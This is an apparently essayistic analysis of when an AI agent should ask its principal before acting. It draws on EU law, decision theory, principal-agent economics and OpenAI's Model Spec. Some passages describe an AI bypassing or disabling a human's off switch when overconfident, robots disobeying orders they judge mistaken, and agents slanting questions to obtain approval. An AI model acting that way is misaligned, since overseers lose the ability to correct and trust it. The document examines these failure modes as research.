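Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, any national court may ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what a provision of EU law means. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must ask if the question arises in its case. The national court suspends the case until it receives an answer about the law, then applies that answer to the facts itself. The duty falls on courts of last instance partly because no higher national court can correct their mistakes, and other courts would tend to repeat those mistakes.

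The test for when such a court may decide alone comes from the Court of Justice's *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), usually called CILFIT. Italian textile firms disputed a charge for health inspections of imported wool. The ministry told Italy's Court of Cassation that the answer under European law was too obvious to need a reference. The Italian court was unsure whether it could decide the case on that basis, so it referred that question to the Court of Justice.

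The European Commission proposed an easygoing standard. National courts could decide for themselves if the answer was "obvious to any lawyer with a modicum of experience". The importers wanted the opposite, a reference whenever a court had to interpret European law, even if its meaning seemed clear. The Court of Justice chose a middle course and allowed a court of last instance to skip a reference in three situations:

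- The question is irrelevant, because no possible answer could affect the outcome.
- The Court of Justice has already settled the point.
- The correct answer is so obvious that it leaves no scope for reasonable doubt.

The last exception is the hardest to apply, because the judge must be convinced that judges in Luxembourg and in the other member states would find the answer "equally obvious". The judge must first compare the law's language versions, remember that a legal term may mean something different in European law than in national law, and read the provision in light of the law's objectives as a whole. The number of official languages has since grown from seven to 24.

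This test helps anyone who is sure of a reading, because it makes them consider whether other competent readers would be sure of the same one. An agent that finds two sets of old backups may feel confident that the principal meant last year's, but it should also consider whether the principal, or a colleague who had seen both sets, would find that equally plain. Shattuck's company commanders knew their own answers but often failed to predict their superior's.

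If courts applied the test literally, they could treat almost no interpretation as obvious, since few judges can compare 24 language versions of a regulation. In 2021 Michal Bobek, an Advocate General who advised the Court, proposed replacing the test. Under his proposal, courts would have to refer a case only when it raised a general question of interpretation that could reasonably have more than one answer and that earlier decisions did not resolve. The Court did not endorse his proposal (Koutrakos 2021, *Consorzio Italian Management e Catania Multiservizi Case C-561/19*).

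The Court did make the existing test more workable in *Consorzio Italian Management*, a case about a contract for cleaning Italian railway stations. According to its press release, *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), the mere fact that a provision can be read in several ways does not create a reasonable doubt. But a court that knows other courts have read the provision differently must be particularly vigilant, and if it decides not to refer, it must explain which of the three exceptions applies. The Court thus distinguished possible readings from those that judges have actually adopted. This distinction is also useful outside the courts, because nearly every instruction can be read in a second way if one looks hard enough.

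### Reasons, delay and blame

The Court tightened the duty to explain in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-767/23 [Remling]* (2026), decided on 24 March. The Dutch authorities had refused a residence permit to a Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children because he already had one in Spain. On appeal, he asked for a reference to the Court. The Dutch Council of State thought the answer was clear from earlier decisions and proposed to dismiss the appeal with a standard formula of a few sentences, as Dutch law allowed. It told the Court that its immigration chamber had given 11,047 judgments on the merits between 2020 and 2023, 85% of them with only summary reasons.

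The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court of last instance that declines to refer a question must give specific and concrete reasons why an exception applies, not just a standard formula. This duty applies if a party has relied on EU law, even if nobody has asked for a reference. How much the court must write depends on the exception. A sentence or two may be enough if the question is irrelevant, and a citation may be enough if the Court of Justice has already answered the same question. A claim that the answer is obvious normally needs more explanation. The national court can also adopt any reasons the lower court gave.

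Writing down why a reference is unnecessary takes less time than making one, and it may reveal that a judge hasn't really thought about whether one is needed. But this requirement does not change when a court must refer a question. Hilpold (2026), in *Per Aspera ad Astra*, expects refusing a reference to become somewhat harder, but points out that the CILFIT criteria are unchanged and that the parties still have no right to a reference.

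A much stricter duty to refer questions would lengthen everyone's wait for a ruling, and references are already slow. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026), the average preliminary ruling took 16.9 months in 2025, slightly less than the 17.2 months of the year before. National courts sent the Court 580 new requests that year. If the Dutch immigration chamber had referred one in twenty of its 11,047 cases, it would have sent about 550 over four years, nearly as many as the Court received from the whole Union in 2025.

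Fear of blame can lead judges to refer cases unnecessarily, as it did in revolutionary France. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest June 2026* (2026) describes a dispute over the licence for an Italian fuel warehouse. Italy's Council of State thought the national rules were compatible with EU law, but it referred the case anyway, and later referred it again. By the second referral, it was worried that its judges could be personally liable under Italian law if they refused to refer a case. The Court of Justice replied that judges who give reasons for refusing are not liable merely because they refused, but only in exceptional cases, such as a serious violation of the law or an arbitrary decision.

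A state may still have to pay compensation when its court fails to make a required reference. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) reports two judgments of 8 September. One concerns employees of the Portuguese airline Air Atlantis, who lost their jobs when it was dissolved in 1993. They argued that another airline, TAP, had taken over part of the business and that EU law therefore protected their jobs. Portugal's Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2009 without referring the question to the Court of Justice. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that the business had been transferred and that the Supreme Court should have made a reference. The workers were still seeking compensation eleven years later.

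The Court held that failing to refer does not by itself make a state liable, so a Romanian farmer's claim in the other case failed. But a failure to refer can help show that a court's error was serious. The Portuguese judges had departed from existing case law and must have known that a question about their approach was already pending in Luxembourg. The Portuguese courts must still make the final finding, but the Court strongly suggested that the breach was serious enough. An agent is in a similar position if it guesses at an answer after learning that someone has already asked the principal the same question.

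### Provoking an answer

American federal judges cannot send Congress a question about what a law means. *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge 2002) proposes that they can sometimes get an answer anyway by choosing a reading that Congress is likely to correct if they are wrong.

Elhauge argues that judges should resolve unclear statutes in the way that best satisfies the preferences a legislature could enact. Usually this means estimating those preferences. But some traditional rules of interpretation seem to do the reverse, favouring readings that legislators probably don't want, that may be bad policy, and that invite Congress to overrule the court. He argues that these rules make sense if their function is to elicit an answer from the legislature.

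The clearest example is the rule of lenity, which tells courts to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Suppose a court cannot tell whether a law covers some kind of fraud. If it wrongly decides that the law does, the mistake may last for decades, because the people in prison have little influence over Congress. If it wrongly decides that the law doesn't, prosecutors and victims will complain, and Congress can quickly amend it. The lenient reading is therefore more likely to lead the legislature to state clearly what it wants, even if the court thinks the harsher reading is slightly more probable.

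A court should use this method only when it is seriously unsure what the legislature wants, one reading is noticeably more likely than the other to prompt the legislature to respond, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. If the legislature's wishes are fairly clear, the court should follow them. Elhauge (2007) thinks traditional rules of interpretation seem to contradict one another because some suit cases where the court should estimate the legislature's preferences and others suit cases where it should elicit them.

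Someone has to lose the case that prompts the correction, perhaps on a reading the judge considers less likely. Congress also corrects the courts less often than it used to. Richard Hasen, an election law scholar, found that it overrode the Supreme Court's readings of statutes an average of twelve times in each two-year Congress between 1975 and 1990, but 2.8 times between 2001 and 2012. The method works only if the legislature is paying attention, because a provocative reading that nobody corrects becomes the law.

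An agent that cannot reach its principal before the migration can use the same reasoning. If it wrongly keeps a set of backups, the disk fills up and the principal will probably notice and say so, but if it wrongly deletes the set, the principal may not find out until somebody needs the files. Keeping them is the better guess even if the agent thinks the principal probably wanted them deleted, unless running out of space would make the migration fail that night.

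## When is asking worth its cost?

An agent that keeps a set of backups because a wrong deletion would be harder to fix than a full disk is comparing the harm from two possible mistakes. Decision theorists put numbers on such comparisons and include the burden of asking. The numbers for a real assignment are usually rough, but they help explain why the same doubt should stop an agent in one case and not in another.

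### The basic rule

Suppose the agent's best reading of an instruction is right with probability *p*. If it acts on that reading and is wrong, the principal loses *w*, so acting costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Asking costs *a*, mostly the principal's time. Assume for now that the principal answers at once and correctly. The agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*w* > *a*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *a*/*w*.

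The agent should ask when its confidence that it is right falls below 1 − *a*/*w*, where *a* is the cost of asking and *w* is the cost of a mistake. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. If a mistake costs fifty times as much, the threshold rises to 98%. If a question costs more than the mistake it might prevent, the agent should never ask.

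*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold does as well on average, provided the agent is calibrated and both costs are fixed and known. The paper studies language models that either act on a yes-or-no prediction or hand the decision to a person.

The rule has a precursor in pattern recognition, where a machine that sorts images into categories can reject a doubtful one and leave it to a person. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when the machine should reject an image, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the version based on costs. In that version, the machine rejects an image when its confidence in the most likely category falls below a threshold that depends on the cost of an error relative to that of a rejection.

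### The backups in minutes

Suppose the agent with two sets of old backups is 90% sure which set the principal meant. If it deleted the wrong set, rebuilding would take 500 minutes, while asking would take 10. Deleting the likelier set without asking would lose 0.1 × 500 = 50 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. Deleting without asking would lose less time on average only if the agent were more than 1 − 10/500 = 98% sure.

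Now suppose the system keeps deleted files for a week, and somebody can undo a wrong deletion in 40 minutes. Deleting would lose only 0.1 × 40 = 4 minutes on average, and the threshold drops to 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. The agent should go ahead, although it is no surer of its reading than before.

It could also move the set it has chosen to another disk. That takes 3 minutes, plus 20 to fix the mistake if it chose the wrong set, for an average of 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5 minutes.

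| Option | Average cost if a wrong deletion costs 500 minutes | Average cost if a wrong deletion costs 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete on the best reading | 50 | 4 |
| Ask first | 10 | 10 |
| Move the files aside | 5 | 5 |

When a wrong deletion loses 500 minutes, moving the files to another disk is better than asking if the agent is more than 65% sure of its reading. Deleting them is best only above about 99.4%. Having a quick, reversible option therefore lowers the confidence below which the agent should ask from 98% to 65%, so it can skip many questions. This assumes that the files do no harm on the other disk. If they hold personal data, moving them might do far more harm than losing 5 minutes.

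### When the agent is too sure

Suppose the agent believes it is 99% likely to be right when the true figure is still 90%. If it chooses only between deleting and asking, it expects deleting to lose an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5 minutes, less than the 10 minutes a question takes, so it deletes. Deleting actually loses an average of 50 minutes, so the agent's overconfidence wastes 40 minutes on average each time.

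DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in an agent's confidence shifts its effective threshold by the same amount. Here the bias is nine percentage points, so an agent that believes its threshold is 98% is really applying one of 89%. An underconfident agent asks too often. If it could undo a wrong deletion in 40 minutes but believed it was only 70% likely to be right, it would spend 10 minutes asking when acting would have taken only 4 on average. Overconfidence is usually the worse fault when mistakes are serious, because a needless question wastes at most the time spent asking, while failing to ask can do as much harm as the mistake itself.

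Being able to move the files instead of deleting them limits the damage from overconfidence. An agent that wrongly believes it is 99% sure would expect to lose 3.2 minutes by moving them and 5 minutes by deleting them, so it would still choose the reversible step.

Developers can partly correct for overconfidence by raising the threshold, but the same increase may not suit every task. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. By the same reasoning, an agent that is overconfident about deletions but not about file names needs a higher threshold only for deletions.

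### More than two readings

The basic rule treats every wrong action as equally bad. Often, though, some mistakes are far worse than others, and the agent has several questions it could ask. The general method for such cases is to calculate the value of information, an idea that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

The agent first finds the action with the lowest expected loss, given what it believes now. It then imagines each answer the principal might give, updates its beliefs, and finds the best action again. Averaging over the answers gives the loss it can expect after asking. In symbols, if *L*(*b*) is the expected loss of the best action under beliefs *b*, then

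value of question *q* = *L*(*b*) − Σ P(*y*) *L*(*b<sub>y</sub>*),

where *y* runs over the possible answers and *b<sub>y</sub>* is what the agent would believe after hearing *y*. The question is worth asking if this value exceeds its cost.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the principal meant last year's backups, a 30% chance that he meant the recent set, and a 10% chance that he meant both. Wrongly deleting the recent set loses 500 minutes, and wrongly deleting last year's loses 100. Leaving a set that should have been deleted loses 60, because the disk is short of space. The table shows the loss in minutes for each combination.

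| Action | He meant last year's (60%) | He meant the recent set (30%) | He meant both (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete last year's | 0 | 160 | 60 | 54 |
| Delete the recent set | 560 | 0 | 60 | 342 |
| Delete both | 500 | 100 | 0 | 330 |
| Delete neither | 60 | 60 | 120 | 66 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to delete last year's set, with an expected loss of 54 minutes. Asking "Which set or sets should go?" would save all 54. Asking "May I delete the recent set?" would save 48 on average, because a yes would leave a small doubt about whether last year's set should go too. Asking "Did you mean both?" would save only 6 on average, because the principal will probably say no and the agent still won't know which set he meant. At 10 minutes a question, the third isn't worth asking, even though all three concern the same ambiguity.

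Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, which the researchers had to reset for each task and each penalty for asking. But the researchers also set the value of success for the method, for example making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as guessing an animal. A principal who says "delete the old backups" rarely adds how bad a mistake would be, so the agent has to estimate that too.

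### Facts that leave the plan unchanged

An agent can be very unsure about something and still have no reason to ask about it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticise methods that choose whichever question most reduces the agent's uncertainty. The answer to such a question may not affect what the agent should do.

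*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems to measure the difference between information that sounds important and information that changes the best plan. In one problem, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to its records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the person it works for knows that the real limit today is 10:00 and that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Both limits sound important, but only the one on vehicle 1 changes the best plan.

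A fact can affect the principal's profit without being worth asking about, if knowing it wouldn't change what the agent does. In a problem about blending sweets, accounting for the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, so the agent should ask about it.

Tang and colleagues measure how badly the safest plan could turn out if the agent doesn't know whether a given fact holds, without assuming that the agent can put probabilities on the missing facts. On their scale, 0 means that one plan is best either way and 1 means total failure. Not knowing vehicle 1's limit scores 0.353 if the agent knows only its records, but 0.007 if it knows everything else. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the score instead rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent therefore cannot rank its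 questions once and ask them in that order, because each answer can change the value of the remaining questions.

### Acting first and being corrected

Sometimes the easiest way to find out what the principal wants is to act and see whether he objects. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant compares the value of asking with the value of acting now, which includes whatever it would learn from a correction. When simulated users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods tested on the same small model. A draft email suits this approach because the principal can read it and change a line in less time than it would take to answer three questions about tone.

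But the principal has to notice the mistake. Suppose a wrong deletion wastes 40 minutes if he spots it within the week and 500 if he doesn't, and he has an 80% chance of spotting it in that time. The average loss is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 500 = 132 minutes. The confidence an agent needs to delete without asking rises from 75% to about 92%, so an agent that is 90% sure should now ask.

### Delay, poor answers and limited attention

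Asking takes longer if the principal is away. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that he won't reply before the migration, and that delaying it would lose 200 minutes. Asking and waiting then loses an average of 10 + 0.25 × 200 = 60 minutes, compared with 50 for deleting on a guess that is right 90% of the time. The agent can reduce the average loss to 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 22.5 minutes by asking early and acting on its best reading if no answer has come by the deadline. This isn't strictly escalation, because the agent eventually stops waiting, and moving the files aside would still lose less time, since it takes only 5 minutes.

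The principal's answer may also be wrong. If following it leads to the right action with probability *r*, the expected loss from asking is *a* + (1 − *r*)*w*, and the threshold for acting without asking falls to *r* − *a*/*w*. If answers are right 95% of the time, the expected loss from asking about the permanent deletion is 10 + 25 = 35 minutes, still less than the 50 from not asking. If they are right 90% of the time, it is 60 minutes, and the agent might as well trust its own reading. These figures are for an agent that simply follows the answer. An agent that weighs the answer against what it already knows can do somewhat better.

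People know their own wishes, but they may misunderstand the question, forget a detail or act on false information, as Fiona Philipp did when her bank telephoned. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the principal in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% when a language model played the principal. The share may differ for real principals, because the participants worked from notes rather than from their own affairs and the researchers had asked them to answer only questions about specific objects. But developers who test an agent only on simulated users will probably overestimate how much it can learn by asking or by waiting for corrections.

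Each question can also make the principal's later answers less reliable. Anthropic's testers, for example, blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. If needless questions reduce the reliability of a principal's answers from 100% to 95%, a later question about a 500-minute mistake loses 25 minutes of its value, which is more than the 10 minutes it takes to answer a question. An agent that considers each question separately will miss this loss, so it should consider the effect on later answers before asking. If the principal will answer only a few questions a day, the agent should save them for the decisions where answers are worth most, or put several into one message. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give their assistant no penalty for messages within a word limit and an increasing penalty for longer ones. The penalty is a crude measure of the attention a message takes,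 but a principal can adjust it.

### An agent that is wrong about its principal

All these calculations use the agent's own estimates. If it has misunderstood what the principal cares about, it will put the wrong losses in the table and may conclude that no question is worth asking. A model of an agent that can ignore its principal helps show when this is likely.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action on a human's behalf. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure whether the action would help or harm her, and it loses nothing by waiting.

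If the human always decides correctly and waiting takes no time, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would harm. Suppose a deletion would save her 20 minutes if it is right and lose her 500 if it is wrong, and the robot is 99% sure that it is right. Acting at once saves her 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 500 = 14.8 minutes on average. Waiting saves her 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, because she would stop the harmful deletion. The 5-minute difference is the value of information. If waiting took 10 minutes, as a question does in the backups example, the robot should act.

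A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to wait for her decision. If she never makes mistakes, it is indifferent between waiting and acting without her. If she sometimes does, it prefers to bypass her because it expects her input only to make the outcome worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine a human who makes random mistakes, but rarely when much is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty about what she wants and shrinks as her decisions become less reliable. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

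Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. They conclude that an agent is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human communicate her preferences first, and finds that a robot dealing with an imperfect human will defer only if it is uncertain. In the original game, the robot has no other way to learn what the human wants. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn her wishes from that source, and then decide. The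 game also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve her. Uncertainty about her wishes would not make an agent with some other goal wait for her answer, unless the answer helped with that goal.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders and may depart from any of them. The robot shares the human's goals but has to infer them from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken. It cannot ask her anything, so the model is about reinterpretation rather than escalation.

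"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that following every order is the best policy only if the human always gives the best order. If she makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of her does better by working out what she wants and acting on that. In the long run, it disobeys only her mistaken orders. It can improve most on obedience when the human errs often, but it then takes longer to learn what she wants.

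This argument for reinterpretation depends on the robot knowing what sort of thing the human cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the human from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often, and it could do worse than one that followed every order. An agent might make this mistake with the backups if it considered disk space and speed but didn't know that a failed migration might need to be rolled back. It would then mistake an order to keep the recent set for a slip. Giving the robot irrelevant extra features did much less harm, because it then obeyed more than it needed to and still learned what the human wanted.

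Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one taken alone. A model with the right features can explain nearly every order, so if many remain unexplained, the robot should suspect its model and keep obeying. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds several of its principal's instructions foolish is probably missing something and should ask before it corrects any of them. Milli and colleagues assume that the human errs in a simple random way, and they acknowledge that real people don't.

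### When interests differ

Economists usually assume instead that the agent has aims of its own. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares letting a better-informed agent decide with having the principal listen to the agent's report and decide herself. He shows that she should delegate unless the extent to which her interests conflict with the agent's is large relative to her own uncertainty.

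The textbook version of his model shows why. A manager must set a budget somewhere between 0 and 100. Only the employee knows the right figure, every figure is equally likely, and the employee wants 10 more than that. The manager's loss is the square of the error. If she delegates, the budget is always 10 too high and her loss is 100. If she asks for the figure, the employee has a reason to inflate it, so she can't take his answer at face value. At best, he can credibly tell her only whether the figure is above or below 30. She then picks 65 or 15, and her average loss is about 308. Delegating is much better, even though she knows he will overspend. If he wanted 30 more, nothing he said would be credible, and she would do slightly better to set the budget at 50 herself, for an average loss of 833, than to delegate, for a loss of 900.

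In this model the agent has information that the principal needs. When an agent is puzzled by "the old backups", the principal has the missing information, because only she knows what she meant. Dessein's argument supports letting an agent decide which files are corrupted, which it can see and the principal can't, but not letting it guess what she wants. The argument also suggests that a biased agent may word its questions to get the answer it wants. For example, an agent that wants to finish quickly may ask, "Shall I clear out the obsolete files?", and get a yes.

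Keeping a veto may not solve this. Dessein finds that a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, but *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) shows that this result does not hold in a different model. For yes-or-no decisions, *Accept or reject* finds that a principal with no information of her own gets the same outcome whether she delegates or decides after hearing the agent's recommendation. An approval prompt is therefore of little use to a principal who knows only what the agent has told her about the action.

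The principal can also delegate within limits. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. A manager had to choose among three projects, and only the worker knew which was best. Their interests matched in three situations and clashed in a fourth. The manager could decide after hearing from the worker, or let the worker choose from the projects she allowed. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of a clash is below 30%, rule out the one that would hurt her most if it is between 30% and about 48%, and allow only one above that.

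Managers who delegated set tighter limits when their interests were more likely to clash with the workers'. But the likelihood of a clash did not clearly affect whether managers delegated or listened, and many kept the decision for themselves. Listening worked better than theory predicted, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it mainly when interests clashed. A principal who doubts an agent's aims may therefore do better to narrow its scope than to require it to ask more questions, since a ban on touching the recent backups works even if the agent's questions are misleading.

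### Which problems go up

Even an agent with no aims of its own shouldn't have to ask the same question every week. Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains how an organisation can divide up knowledge when it takes effort to find the person who can solve a problem. Production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rare or hard ones to specialists, so most people don't spend time learning solutions they would rarely use.

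An agent should compare the time it takes to learn an answer once with the time it takes to ask for it each time. If the principal needs 60 minutes to write a clear policy on backups and each question takes 10, the policy saves time if more than six questions would come up. A problem that comes up once in five years isn't worth a policy, so the agent should ask when it happens. If questions took less time, fewer policies would be worth writing and the agent should take more problems to its principal.

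Garicano's workers can tell when they don't know a solution, so they never pass off a wrong answer as a right one. But an agent that misreads an instruction may not realise that it has a problem to pass on. When some mistakes do more harm than others, how often a problem comes up is also a poor guide to whether the agent should ask. Deleting files may be one of an agent's most common tasks, but under the threshold formula it would still ask the principal about a permanent deletion it was unsure about, and would settle a rare question about a file name itself.

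## What rules do AI developers set, and do human norms carry over?

An agent that uses a threshold still has to judge how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. AI developers try to shape those judgements by publishing documents that describe how a model should read instructions and when it should ask, and by training their models to follow them.

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The current version dates from 29 October 2026. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Spec with its predecessor and finds that it still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks this contrast has, if anything, widened.

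### A prediction is not a decision

OpenAI wants its models to go beyond the words of an instruction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The first of the Spec's five values is faithfulness to human intent, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarizes as understanding what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word.

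Taken alone, that would allow a lot of reinterpretation, but the passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's new Spec limit it. A model that reads instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The model should therefore consider how the user might react to a relevant fact, an overlooked consequence or a chance to think again, and it can then raise the point. It may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

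OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the user may regret sending. The model can mention this and help the user reflect, but the user decides whether to send it. Similarly, an agent told to delete the recent backups might predict that the principal would keep them if he remembered that a failed migration needs them. That prediction is a good reason to remind him, but no reason to keep the backups if he still wants them gone. This is close to DeMott's view that a legal agent follows the principal's present wishes, whatever the agent thinks of the principal's interests.

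The rule can't forbid acting on all predictions, because interpreting an unclear instruction always involves predicting what the principal meant. An agent that deletes last year's set has predicted that the principal meant last year's. The rule makes most sense for reinterpretation, where the principal has already decided something and the agent expects him to change his mind. OpenAI extends the same approach to developers' instructions and to its own, including those in the Spec.

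Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possibilities if it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Covering the possibilities works well for written answers, such as giving both the line count and the number of bytes when someone asks for a file's size, but badly for actions. If a user asks a model to delete "the old backups" and the phrase could mean either of two sets, covering both readings would mean deleting both sets.

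The new version also has a section on context, such as memories and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. It must keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and should not treat a one-time request as a standing preference. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority. So an agent that has seen its principal archive files for a year may take "clear these out" to mean "archive these", but may not do the same with "delete these".

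All of this describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### The 2025 rule on scope

The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated 27 October, had a much blunter rule about how far an agent could go. The rule was at the root level, the highest of five levels of authority. Only OpenAI can write root rules, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them come system rules, which OpenAI can vary between products, then instructions from developers building applications on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which even hints from the context can override.

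Under the 2025 rule, an agent and its user had to share a clear understanding of a long task's scope. The scope covered which sub-goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, such as money spent or data used, and when the agent had to pause for approval. Some scopes came with the product, as with a coding tool that could change code without asking when automatic edits were switched on. In other cases, the agent had to propose the scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London with a hotel near Canary Wharf and tells the agent to book everything. The agent first proposes flights from San Francisco on the given dates, non-stop if possible, a three-night stay, airport transfers, a budget of $4,000, and a 24-hour deadline for finishing all bookings, then asks for corrections.

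That reply serves the same purpose as Sherman's letter to Grant. The user never mentioned a budget or non-stop flights, so the list shows the agent's assumptions while they are still easy to correct. The reply also asks several questions in one message. OpenAI wanted scopes to settle the most consequential uncertainties and avoid needless interruptions later. It warned that asking people to confirm trivial steps could train them to approve everything.

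The agent had to keep to the agreed scope unless the original user or developer approved a change. OpenAI wrote that "no exceptions apply," even if going outside the scope seemed to be in the user's best interest. If the agent could not finish the task within the scope, or a wider one would give much better results, it had to say so and seek approval. Every scope also needed a time limit, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new one. Any sub-agents worked under the same limits.

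OpenAI's 2025 rule was stricter than the human rules. A ship's master could sell a rotting cargo if he could not reach its owner, and a US officer who loses radio contact must use his initiative. An agent under the 2025 rule could not act on its own judgment in this way, however urgent the case. OpenAI may have had good reason for this. An agent's belief that a user would welcome an exception may be mistaken, while a computer can check a spending limit or a list of permitted tools. OpenAI proposed recording scopes in a structured form so that the platform could enforce and audit them. Under such a rule, the agent must stand by in an emergency that nobody provided for. A principal can make this less likely by writing emergencies into the scope, for example by allowing the agent to halt the migration if the disk is about to fill up.

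It is unclear whether the rule survives in this form. Neither Constantin nor KIberblick mentions it, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports only that the chain of command, the order in which instructions take priority, was updated. Mowshowitz thinks the levels of authority are fundamentally unchanged, and notes a new statement that the model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. For instance, an agent barred from the finance server could not have a sub-agent log in for it. This closes a loophole in whatever limits apply, but it doesn't show that the ban on exceptions remains.

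### Side effects move down the list

The side-effects rule was also a root rule in 2025. The agent had to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps it could easily undo. Before doing anything permanent, it was supposed to consider making a backup or doing a dry run. In October 2026 OpenAI moved the rule to the user level, so an explicit instruction can now override it. Newsroom America reports that the company also expanded the guidance.

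Mowshowitz regrets the demotion but relays the assessment of Opus, an Anthropic model, that it changes nothing in practice because of what users could already do. That is probably right for users who give the model direct orders, since even the old rule let them agree to a scope that included permanent deletions. The change may matter more when a developer stands between OpenAI and the user, because under the 2025 definitions developers can also override user-level defaults. A company could therefore build a clean-up tool that tells the model to delete immediately and never make copies, and its customers might not know.

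The part of the old rule that stayed at the root says that the model must treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this requirement, an agent could justify a reckless deletion by deciding that the server was probably fake.

### Easy examples

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers". Several considerations support the same answer, so neither the model nor a human reader learns what to do when considerations conflict.

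One example that KIberblick describes fits his complaint, though he may not have had it in mind. An agent that pays a user's bills automatically receives one with changed bank details. It should ask before paying, because new bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, the money may be impossible to recover, the user can answer in a moment, and a day's delay rarely matters. An agent could misjudge any one of these factors and still reach the right answer. It would learn more from a regular supplier's bill that is 15% higher than usual and due tonight, while the user is on a flight. Asking then risks a late fee, and paying risks an overcharge that the supplier might refund.

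Simple examples are useful because people can agree on the right answers, and a model that fails them will also fail the hard ones. But only close cases show where a model's threshold between acting and asking lies. If every example of asking involves likely fraud and every example of acting involves a trivial choice, a model could match them all with its threshold almost anywhere in between.

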